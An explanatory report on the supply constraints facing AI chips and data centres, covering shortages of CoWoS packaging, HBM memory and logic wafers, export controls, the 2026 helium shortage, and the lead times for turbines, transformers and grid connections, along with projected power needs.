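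A normal circuit board has no room for more than 8,000 data wires beside one processor. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), puts the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. If this step fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both the processor and the memory. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages succeed with the older version of CoWoS and somewhat fewer with the newer version that Nvidia's latest chips need.

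A processor would sit idle most of the time without HBM, which can't deliver its data without the package. The processor, HBM and package are therefore close to perfect complements in the short run.

### How long each takes to expand

Packaging has expanded fastest. Epoch AI's figures, which come from industry analysts, put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000–40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The analysts expected 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. At the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and was expected to grow 1.4-fold in 2026.

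Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes some that cover five times the largest area a standard lithography machine can print at once, and it plans packages of nine and fourteen times that area, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. The machine's limit is about 26 by 33 millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 of today's largest packages, nine of the next size or five of the largest planned. The larger packages would each hold more processors and memory, but because fewer fit on a wafer, the number of wafers a month is an increasingly poor guide to the number of finished packages.

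Memory takes longer because HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, and making more DRAM requires more clean factory space and supplies such as helium. SK hynix, the Korean company that leads the HBM market, announced its M15X plant in April 2024 and expects it to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, more than two and a half years later (SK hynix, 2026). HBM also needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio could approach four with the newest generation, HBM4, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. A wafer moved from phone memory to HBM therefore yields only about a third as many bits.

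The lead time for the processors themselves depends on whether the manufacturing process already exists. Developing a new generation of transistors, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Adding a factory for an existing generation is quicker. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the company's next earnings call. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

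### Who used the supply in 2025

Nobody publishes a count of the components that go into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from company accounts for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It first used revenue, prices and product mix to infer how many chips each company sold. It then moved each sale back by about two months, to when the factories used the parts, and added chips still in stock. Finally, it multiplied the number of chips by the silicon area, memory and packaging each one needs, allowing for failures.

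To find each company's share, Epoch AI also had to estimate the total supply. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis had separately estimated TSMC's output that quarter at 385,000. If TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, Epoch AI's figure implies a world total of about 445,000.

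Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a range and repeatedly drew random values from it, as Ho and colleagues did for chip efficiency. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, provided one check on the method. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 stock when the United States restricted sales of the chip in April 2025. Dividing that by the estimated cost of each chip's parts gives 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that others had reported.

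In March 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the four companies used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, the silicon from which manufacturers cut processors. A later version of the model estimates the shares at 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for logic. In the quarterly estimates, the tightest constraint shifts from packaging to memory.

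| Quarter | Share of packaging capacity used by the four | Share of HBM used by the four |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October–December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging column is the better evidence of a shortage because it compares use with capacity. Epoch AI measured the supply of HBM by the value of memory makers' sales, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. A share of 97% therefore means that the four companies bought nearly all the HBM sold, which would also be true if memory factories had run at half capacity. Other evidence does point to a memory shortage, since all three makers had effectively sold out and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

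The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for $19 billion of the increase, or nearly two thirds, while packaging and logic added about $4 billion each. Much of the rise in memory spending came from chip designs that use more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200 and 80 for the H100. Memory made up an estimated 63% of component costs at the end of 2025, and would have made up 54% even with Epoch AI's lowest plausible cost for HBM and highest plausible costs for everything else.

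### Outbidding the phone makers

Makers of phones, laptops and network equipment bought most of the advanced logic wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers together. TSMC's factories were busy, but AI companies could outbid other customers for wafers. They could not gain much HBM or CoWoS capacity this way, because other industries used little of it.

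AI companies can easily afford to outbid others for logic. Logic made up about 13% of the component cost of an AI chip in 2025, so even doubling the wafer price would have raised that cost by only about 13%. The components are also a small part of the selling price. Epoch AI estimates that the parts in an H200 cost $3,480, and the chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

But AI companies can gain many wafers by outbidding other buyers only while those buyers still have a large share. Nvidia's new Rubin chips, Google's recent processors and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3-nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output that year and 86% in 2027. These figures include the server processors and network chips that AI data centres need, and leave out the 5-nanometre wafers in Epoch AI's 12%, so comparing them with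 that 12% exaggerates how fast AI's share is growing. If the estimates are roughly right, though, phone makers will soon have few 3-nanometre wafers left to give up.

Chiam and colleagues also calculated that if phone makers released a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers for 2026, those wafers would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, or 1.5 million more of Google's. AI chip makers may get some of these wafers without outbidding phone makers, because expensive memory raises the price of phones, which reduces phone sales and therefore orders for phone processors. A memory shortage can thus ease the shortage of logic, though the extra AI chips would also need HBM.

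Selling fewer phones and other consumer devices would also free memory for AI chips. In the same analysis, a 25% fall in these sales would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, counted in bits. But a bit of HBM needs three times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers also had less reason to switch production to HBM in 2026, because the price of ordinary DRAM had risen so far that it was about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts.

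### What the export controls freed

Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM until the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, and they stocked up before the controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion. In Epoch AI's data, the share of HBM going to buyers other than the four American designers fell from 36% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 15% in the next quarter.

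The stockpiling makes that drop overstate the lasting change, so annual figures are a better guide. Buyers other than the four designers spent about $6 billion on HBM in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. That $2.5 billion fall equals about 13% of the increase in the four designers' HBM spending, so most of their additional memory came from higher production, if prices were roughly steady. However, Chinese demand would presumably have grown without the controls. If the other buyers had kept their third of the market, they would have spent $12 billion in 2025, so the controls could have freed as much as $8 billion of memory for American companies.

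Even that estimate assumes that Nvidia can use the stacks China doesn't buy. But most of what Samsung shipped in December 2024 was probably HBM2e, an older type of memory that is too slow for Nvidia's newest chips, so the controls mainly freed factory space rather than finished memory.

Export controls on complete chips also wasted some HBM and packaging capacity. Nvidia had already used both to make the unsold H20s in early 2025, when packaging was scarcest. At the end of 2025, it reportedly also had about 700,000 H200s in stock, probably for Chinese customers, while it waited for permission to export them.

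### Supply in late 2026

In October 2026, memory was still in very short supply. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It has signed long-term contracts, typically for five years, for more than half of its production in 2027 and 2028. With these contracts and the orders under discussion, the company's DRAM and HBM are "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026).

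Some customers have started moving from stacks of twelve memory chips to stacks of eight, so that the same amount of memory goes into more AI processors, as Dong (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, an account of SK hynix's earnings call. Each chip in the newer stacks holds more data, which makes up for much of the loss. Processors can thus replace some memory, but each one can then handle fewer requests.

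Packaging capacity has become scarce again. In March, Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, and noted that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He also described the gap between supply and demand for the most advanced wafers as very big, but would not give a number. The packaging shortage was severe enough that Wei welcomed a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, which connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Intel is preparing to mass-produce it for products due in 2027.

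Suppliers benefit from describing demand as strong, and customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said he believes each customer's forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Prices are harder to exaggerate. SK hynix's operating profit rose from 47% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 80% a year later, which would be hard to explain without a real shortage.

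### Did the shortages slow AI?

Quarterly sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a pause before Rubin, which had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales figures. Even so, the total computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, Epoch AI reported in November.

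An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year is consistent with the newer figure because it covers the total stock of AI chips rather than new sales. It also starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023.

Part of the slowdown can be explained without a shortage. In 2023, companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after ChatGPT's release, and they started from a small base. Few industries could keep growing sixfold a year. But packaging capacity alone would have made sixfold growth very difficult in 2024. It grew 2.6-fold that year, so each packaging wafer would have had to deliver 2.3 times as much computing power as in 2023.

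Weaker demand is an unlikely explanation for the slower growth in 2024 and 2025. It would have lowered prices and left chips unsold, but memory makers' profits soared, and in early 2026 the price of renting an H100 was rising even though the chip was almost two generations old. TSMC also inspects its customers' data centres to check that its chips will not sit in storage, and in October it reported that construction and power supplies in the United States looked good. SK hynix's finance chief did acknowledge in October that large companies were looking more closely at the returns on their AI projects, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), which draws on Reuters, but that caution came too late to explain the earlier slowdown.

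Supply and demand are also harder to separate over several years, because today's capacity depends on how much manufacturers expected to sell years ago. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Memory makers have even more reason to be careful, after decades of booms that ended in gluts. SK hynix plans to adjust the size and timing of its investment to demand, despite its full order book. Some of the 2026 shortage therefore comes from doubts that manufacturers had about AI demand two or three years earlier.

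SK hynix says that customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. If twice as much memory had meant twice as many AI chips, the industry would be roughly nine months ahead of where it is, since sales of computing power double every nine months. The actual delay is probably shorter, because shortages of packaging, logic wafers and electricity would probably have prevented much of that gain, and some of the orders may be inflated.

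The effect on the best models' capabilities would be smaller still. Mertens and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.27, enough to raise a score of 50% to 56%. Leading developers can also make up for part of a shortage by taking compute from other users, since Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

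Shortages limit the use of AI more directly, because every answer takes up processor time and memory. Anthropic added $6 billion to its annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues believe a lack of compute kept it from adding more. Smaller buyers had fewer options. SemiAnalysis asked every specialist AI cloud company it knew for a small group of processors, but other customers had already booked all of them.

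## The helium shortage of 2026

In March 2026, the world lost about a third of its helium supply within days, whereas the shortages of memory and packaging had built up over years as demand outgrew factory capacity. All advanced chip factories use helium, and according to early reports, the loss would affect them within weeks.

### A by-product that is hard to store

Helium forms underground when uranium and thorium decay, and some of it collects in the same rock as natural gas. Producers separate it by cooling the gas until nearly everything else has turned to liquid. A plant that makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export already does most of this cooling, so it can recover helium at little extra cost. Gas Processing News' *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain* (2026) explains that when LNG production stops, helium production stops too. A high helium price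 is not enough to restart it, because companies run these plants for the LNG rather than the helium.

Few countries produce much helium. An analyst quoted by Business Today put the 2025 supply at about 190 million cubic metres, of which the United States produced 81 million, Qatar 63 million and Russia 18 million. Qatar's share comes from a single industrial complex, Ras Laffan.

Helium is also hard to store. It stays liquid only below about −269°C, and heat slowly leaks into even the best insulated shipping container. After roughly six weeks, the liquid has warmed so much that the container must release gas, which escapes into the atmosphere for good. Companies can store large amounts for longer only in underground salt caverns. The three large sites are in Texas, Germany and Russia. The American government sold its own helium reserve in 2024.

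### What helium does in a chip factory

Helium's most important use in chipmaking is cooling. To etch a pattern, a machine bombards the wafer with charged particles, which heat it. The chamber is nearly a vacuum, so little heat escapes through the gas around the wafer. The wafer lies on a cooled plate, but the two surfaces touch at only a few points, so little heat passes directly between them. The machine therefore feeds helium into the thin gap behind the wafer, where it carries heat to the plate about six times as well as nitrogen would. Hydrogen conducts heat even better, but it burns and reacts with other materials. Helium is inert, so a small leak into the chamber does no harm.

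Technicians also use helium to find leaks. They spray it around the outside of a vacuum chamber while a detector inside picks up any atoms that get through. Helium atoms are small enough to pass through tiny cracks, and ordinary air contains so little helium that false alarms are rare. Factories also use helium to flush air and leftover chemicals out of pipes and chambers, and to carry reactive vapours to the wafer.

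Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics told Business Today that making a leading-edge processor involves more than 30 steps that use helium, and the newest HBM about 20. He put consumption at 8–10 litres of liquid helium per wafer in the 45-nanometre generation and about 240 litres in the 2-nanometre generation. The upward trend is plausible, but the amounts look too high, because helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). At the pre-war contract price of at least $15 a litre, 240 litres would cost at least $3,600. A factory that recycled 90% of the helium would still spend at least $360 per wafer, which is more than 1% of the price of even a $30,000 wafer.

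### From the closure of the strait to November

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began at the end of February and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 2 March, after Iranian drone attacks on Ras Laffan, Qatar's state gas company stopped producing LNG and its by-products. Two days later it declared force majeure, a legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from supplying its customers (Fortune, 2026).

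Missile strikes on 18 March damaged Qatar's gas plants. The damage reduced the country's helium exports by about 310 million cubic feet a year, or 14%, according to the Qatar Financial Centre, and repairs could take up to five years. But that loss is only about 5% of world supply. Most of the missing helium could come back without repairs, once ships could pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz.

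That was hard to predict. In mid-June, while American and Iranian officials were negotiating, Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) cited a source who said the undamaged plants could be back at full output within a month. But attacks on shipping continued, and The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026) reported that Qatar's LNG exports in September were still less than a quarter of the pre-war average.

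In July, China temporarily banned helium exports. It produces little helium but refines the gas and distributes it to chipmakers across Asia. Industry executives believed China wanted to protect its own factories. Russian export restrictions and the outage in Qatar together cut off about half of world supply for a time, according to Gasworld's *Supply chain lessons from helium's latest shock*.

By November, Qatar was sending LNG tankers through the strait with their tracking systems switched off. It expected to export 3.3 million tonnes that month, about half the pre-war level, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Helium exports may recover more slowly, because helium leaves in containers on cargo ships, whose owners must also be willing to make the crossing.

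Buyers without long-term contracts pay spot prices, which doubled in the first weeks of the war. A former executive of the gas supplier Air Liquide said in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* that spot prices had tripled by October. Contract prices rose less, from $15–22 a litre before the war to $22–35 in the summer.

### Did the output of AI chips fall?

The main chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, got 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025. Estimates for Taiwan conflict. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, puts Qatar's share of the island's rare-gas imports, which include helium and other gases, at nearly 88% in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. Firstpost, which is less precise about the period, puts Qatar's share of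 Taiwan's helium at about 30%.

TSMC shows no sign of having lost output. Its revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. The third quarter is the most informative because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the factory, so wafers started after the March strikes would have reached customers from about June. Third-quarter revenue exceeded the top of TSMC's forecast, $45.8 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

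Higher prices can raise revenue without an increase in production, and 2-nanometre wafers, which cost more than older ones, rose from 3% to 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue between the second and third quarters. But TSMC also reported that its factories ran closer to full capacity in the second quarter than in the first, which would be surprising if it were short of helium. Epoch AI found that Google's Broadcom-supplied computing power doubled in the third quarter, which also suggests that the shortage was not holding back chip production.

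TSMC's statements fit these figures. In April, in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief said that the company bought helium from several regions, had stocks in hand and expected no near-term effect on operations, though gas prices would probably rise. In July, TSMC's executives did not mention helium in their prepared remarks.

The evidence for memory is weaker. GMT8 Press reported that a Samsung representative said in the spring that the company had enough stock and expected minimal short-term impact. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted SK hynix as saying in March that there was "almost no chance" of any effect. Both companies had good reason to reassure customers. Samsung later forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, but memory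 prices had risen so much that this is weak evidence of how many chips it made.

Outside observers found no large effect on memory either. Ten weeks into the shortage, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson) reported no measurable change in the chip industry's sales or production. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. This evidence would reveal a serious fall in memory output, but slightly slower growth would be hard to detect.

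Some smaller companies did suffer. VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip equipment, said in March that the shortage was already affecting its production, according to Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026). Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota makes chips for cars, servers and the American military, and one of its three helium suppliers began rationing the gas.

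### How the factories kept running

Chipmakers first drew on their stocks. A leading factory typically keeps enough helium for two to six weeks, but TrendForce reports that TSMC had more than two months' supply, and suppliers said Samsung and SK hynix had enough for four to six months. These stocks could cover the spring and part of the summer, but by late November the war was in its ninth month.

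Recycling made the stocks last longer. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses at its leading factories, according to Hutcheson. At 80% recovery, a stock lasts five times as long as it would without recycling. Samsung also has a recycling system and is investing to speed up its expansion.

New supply came mainly from the United States, whose helium exports rose 70% after the war began. Samsung and SK hynix accepted higher prices in new long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, two gas companies that get most of their helium from the United States. Air Products also drew on its storage cavern in Texas. In March the consultant Phil Kornbluth estimated that other sources could replace only about half of the lost supply, as The National reported. His estimate included 600–700 million cubic feet from a new Russian plant, but Russia's export restrictions made some of that unavailable.

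Users other than chipmakers therefore made most of the cuts in helium use. Chipmakers buy between a fifth and a quarter of the world's helium. If world supply falls by 30%, other sources replace half of the loss, and chipmakers keep buying a quarter of the original total, the amount left for everyone else falls from 75% of the original total to 60%, a cut of one fifth. If nothing replaced the lost supply, other users would have to cut their use by two fifths.

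Chipmakers could outbid other buyers because helium is a small part of their costs. If helium accounts for 1% of the cost of a wafer, tripling its price adds only 2% to that cost. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected the shortage to reduce its profit margin by about half a percentage point. In Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, an analyst at Moody's says chip companies "have almost no sensitivity to high helium prices".

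Other users, such as hospitals, rocket companies and builders of quantum computers, often cannot pay as much. A laboratory at the University of Chicago that helps develop cancer drugs has to top up the liquid helium in its magnets every couple of months, or they break. CBS News reports that the laboratory's supplier offered it only half of what it had used the year before, and that its backup supplier then began to run out too. The laboratory had to decide which of its machines to give up.

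### Was helium irreplaceable?

No other unreactive gas cools a wafer as well as helium. Neon is also inert, but it conducts heat only about a third as well and might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist told Marketplace. There is little evidence that factories dealt with the shortage by switching to another gas.

But chipmakers found helium elsewhere, reused what they had and took it from other buyers. Many warnings that chip production would fall were based on the lack of a substitute for helium, which would reduce production only if chipmakers could not do any of these things. In the economic terms used earlier, the elasticity of substitution between helium and other gases at one etching machine is close to zero, but the elasticity between Qatari and American helium is high, apart from the cost and delay of shipping.

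These defences could weaken. Helium stored in caverns gets used up, and chipmakers that have switched from Qatari to American helium now depend heavily on the United States. In October the American government put helium on its list of critical materials. A second large outage while Qatar's exports remain low would leave chipmakers far less helium to buy from other users, although a processing plant planned in Wyoming would help.

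### Neon, gallium and the gases that chips use up

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused a similar scare over neon, which fills the lasers in deep ultraviolet lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, had supplied 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon, according to a Reuters estimate cited by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. The siege of Mariupol destroyed Ingas, and Cryoin suspended work. Prices soared, but no large chipmaker is known to have stopped production for lack of neon. Air everywhere contains neon, so companies in other countries could extract and purify more of it, though building the equipment took time.

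A government decision, rather than a battle, cut off supplies of gallium and germanium. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. It began to require export licences for both in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024. Prices outside China rose steeply. But AI processors are made of silicon with very little germanium, so the ban mainly threatened the parts around them, such as power converters and the lasers and fibres that link servers. Both metals also keep for years, so companies and governments can stockpile them far more easily than helium.

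China suspended the ban in November 2025, but only until 27 November 2026, and kept the licence requirement. It is unclear whether the ban has returned. The most recent extension, announced on 9 November 2026, applies to separate controls on batteries and on rare earths, which robot motors need for their magnets. It postpones those controls until 10 January 2027, according to Powell in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?*. Buyers struggle to plan around such short extensions, even while the material keeps arriving. A government can also aim a ban at particular buyers and try to stop others from reselling to them, whereas the closure of Hormuz left everyone free to bid for American helium.

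Powell argues that fluorine-based gases are the more serious risk. They include nitrogen trifluoride, which cleans the chambers of chipmaking machines, and tungsten hexafluoride, which supplies the metal for some of a chip's wiring. China makes much of the world's supply of these gases or their raw materials, and its own chip factories need more of them every year. Powell is a critic of American AI policy, and South Korean and Japanese companies also make the gases. But two of the defences that worked for helium would be much weaker for these gases. They break down in use, so factories cannot simply collect and reuse them. Their main buyers are chip and display makers, so in a shortage AI companies would bid mostly against other electronics companies, with no large group of users outside the industry to take supply from.

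## Electricity generation and grid equipment

A data centre has to get its electricity over power lines or from generators beside the building. That leaves it with fewer options in a shortage than chipmakers that lost their Qatari helium, which could ship it in from Texas. Both ways of supplying power need equipment that few companies make, and much of it takes longer to get than the data centre takes to build.

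### From the power plant to the chip

Most power plants use a turbine to turn a generator. In a gas turbine, hot gas from burning fuel pushes against rows of blades. A steam turbine uses steam instead, and the heat to make it can come from coal, a nuclear reactor, hot rock or the exhaust of a gas turbine. The generator typically produces electricity at around 20,000 volts. A transformer, made of coils of wire around a steel core, then raises this to several hundred thousand volts for transmission.

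Transmitting power at high voltage reduces losses. Power is voltage times current, but the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so a line at ten times the voltage carries the same power with a hundredth of the loss. Carrying a gigawatt takes about 1,700 amperes in each of a line's three conductors at 345,000 volts, but would take 1.2 million at 480 volts.

Near the data centre, transformers in a substation lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts, and smaller distribution transformers lower it to a few hundred. Switchgear, a set of circuit breakers and switches, cuts off any part that fails. Power supplies in the server racks turn the alternating current into direct current, and converters beside each processor lower its voltage to less than 1 volt. A 1,000-watt chip running at 0.7 volts draws more than 1,400 amperes, so the last converter must be very close to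 it.

Epoch AI estimates that processors use about 40% of the power in a large AI data centre at peak. The rest goes to other server parts, network equipment, cooling and losses, so a 1,000-watt processor needs about 2,500 watts from the power plant.

### The slowest part sets the opening date

Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Grid to Chip* that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and a grid takes 5 to 10 years to expand. In the table below, the average waits for transformers come from the energy site REGlobal, and the longest wait for a large transformer comes from Techstrong IT. The turbine figures come from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, and the wait for a grid connection comes from the magazine Works in Progress.

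| Part | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 18–36 months |
| Distribution transformer | About 1 year |
| Large power transformer | 2.6 years on average, up to 5 |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18–36 months |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the American grid | 4.6 years (median) |
| Expanding the grid | 5–10 years |

A developer can order everything at once, so these times overlap and the slowest part determines the completion date. If the building takes two years and its power depends on a large turbine ordered the same day, the finished building will have no electricity for three years.

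In 2021, large gas turbines took about two years to arrive. Worldwide orders rose from 399 turbines in 2024 to 846 in 2025, and their combined capacity rose from 58 to 100 gigawatts, according to Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) figures cited by The Vanguard USA. The average capacity per turbine therefore fell from about 146 megawatts to about 119, which is consistent with a shift towards smaller models that arrive sooner.

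Gas turbine factories are hard to expand because the hottest blades are difficult to make. These blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need cooling channels, special coatings and alloys with scarce ingredients such as rhenium and hafnium. Skilled casting workers are also scarce. Many turbines installed around 2000 are also due for major overhauls, which use the same workshops and parts.

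In July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the three companies that dominate the gas turbine market, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). All three companies are expanding, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects lead times to start falling by 2027. But with today's five-year wait, a large turbine ordered now would arrive at the end of 2031, so most of the large turbines that can run by 2030 already have buyers.

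Large transformers took 24 to 30 months to deliver before 2020. Manufacturers build many of them to order and are short of factory space, workers, copper and the special steel for the cores. Prices for grid equipment have risen by 37% to 80%. Shortages became so bad in 2025 that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own transformers, a manager at the company told The Information.

A connection to the grid also needs the operator's permission. The operator first studies how a new plant or data centre would change the flow of power and whether the lines and substations can carry it. Many operators used to handle applications in order of arrival, which encouraged developers to apply early for projects they might never build. Britain, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to build. The total lead time for a data centre ranges from about two and a half years in Dallas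 to seven in Virginia and ten in Tokyo, according to Song and colleagues.

Oracle said OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to 20 buildings, but the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. *Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, 2026) reports that two finished data centres in Silicon Valley stood idle at the start of 2026 because their electrical equipment had not arrived. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that close to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, and that shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries were among the main reasons.

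Some of this grid capacity exists but goes unused for most of the year, because operators size the grid for the few hours of highest demand. They usually assume that a new data centre will draw full power during those hours. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, provided they did it at peak times. For one data centre, that equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. Data centres would lose little computing, but they would have to interrupt training runs or switch to batteries.

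### How much power AI may need in 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used data on 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025 to project the size of the largest one in June 2030. The number of chips in the leading machine had grown 1.6-fold a year, and its power use 2.0-fold. xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts in March 2025. If growth continued from there at the same rates, the largest machine in June 2030 would have about 2 million chips and draw about 9 gigawatts.

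That is 4.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, compared with 1.5 for Colossus. Each chip would also do ten times as much arithmetic, so the machine would do about 3.4 times as much per watt, an improvement of 26% a year. If efficiency instead improved by 40% a year, as it has for leading AI processors, the same machine would need only about 5 gigawatts.

The projection has so far been too low. It was 600 megawatts for June 2026, but that month Colossus 2 in Memphis reached 946 megawatts for its computing hardware alone. By November the largest site was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and losses bring the total there to roughly 1.2 gigawatts.

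From that level, reaching 9 gigawatts by June 2030 would require the record to double about every 15 months, which is slower than the recent pace but faster than current building plans imply. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 17 months. But Epoch AI counts planned sites only after construction has begun, and a gigawatt site takes only about two years to build, so a larger one could still open in 2028.

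A data centre can serve many users and run many experiments at once, so its power is not the power of one training run. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The method divides growth in training compute by two things that reduce the power needed:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in training time).

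If compute grows 4.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40% and training runs get 15% longer each year, the power needed grows 4.5/(1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold, a year. The forecast range for demand is 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

The largest known training run still drew only a little over 100 megawatts in August 2026, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*. Developers disclose little about their newest models, so the true record may be higher. From 100 megawatts, power draw would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for four years to reach even the bottom of the EPRI range. The 16-gigawatt training run is therefore much less likely than the 9-gigawatt site.

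A training run can also use several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. No site would then need a connection larger than any existing one. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts. But together the sites would still need as many turbines and transformers as a single site, or slightly more.

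Demand from all AI data centres matters more to the makers of this equipment. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed grows about 1.8-fold a year (2.5/1.4) and passes 100 gigawatts in early 2028. If the United States has half the total, it would then have about 50 gigawatts. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) also forecasts at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. EPRI and Epoch AI called such figures plausible by about 2030, two years later.

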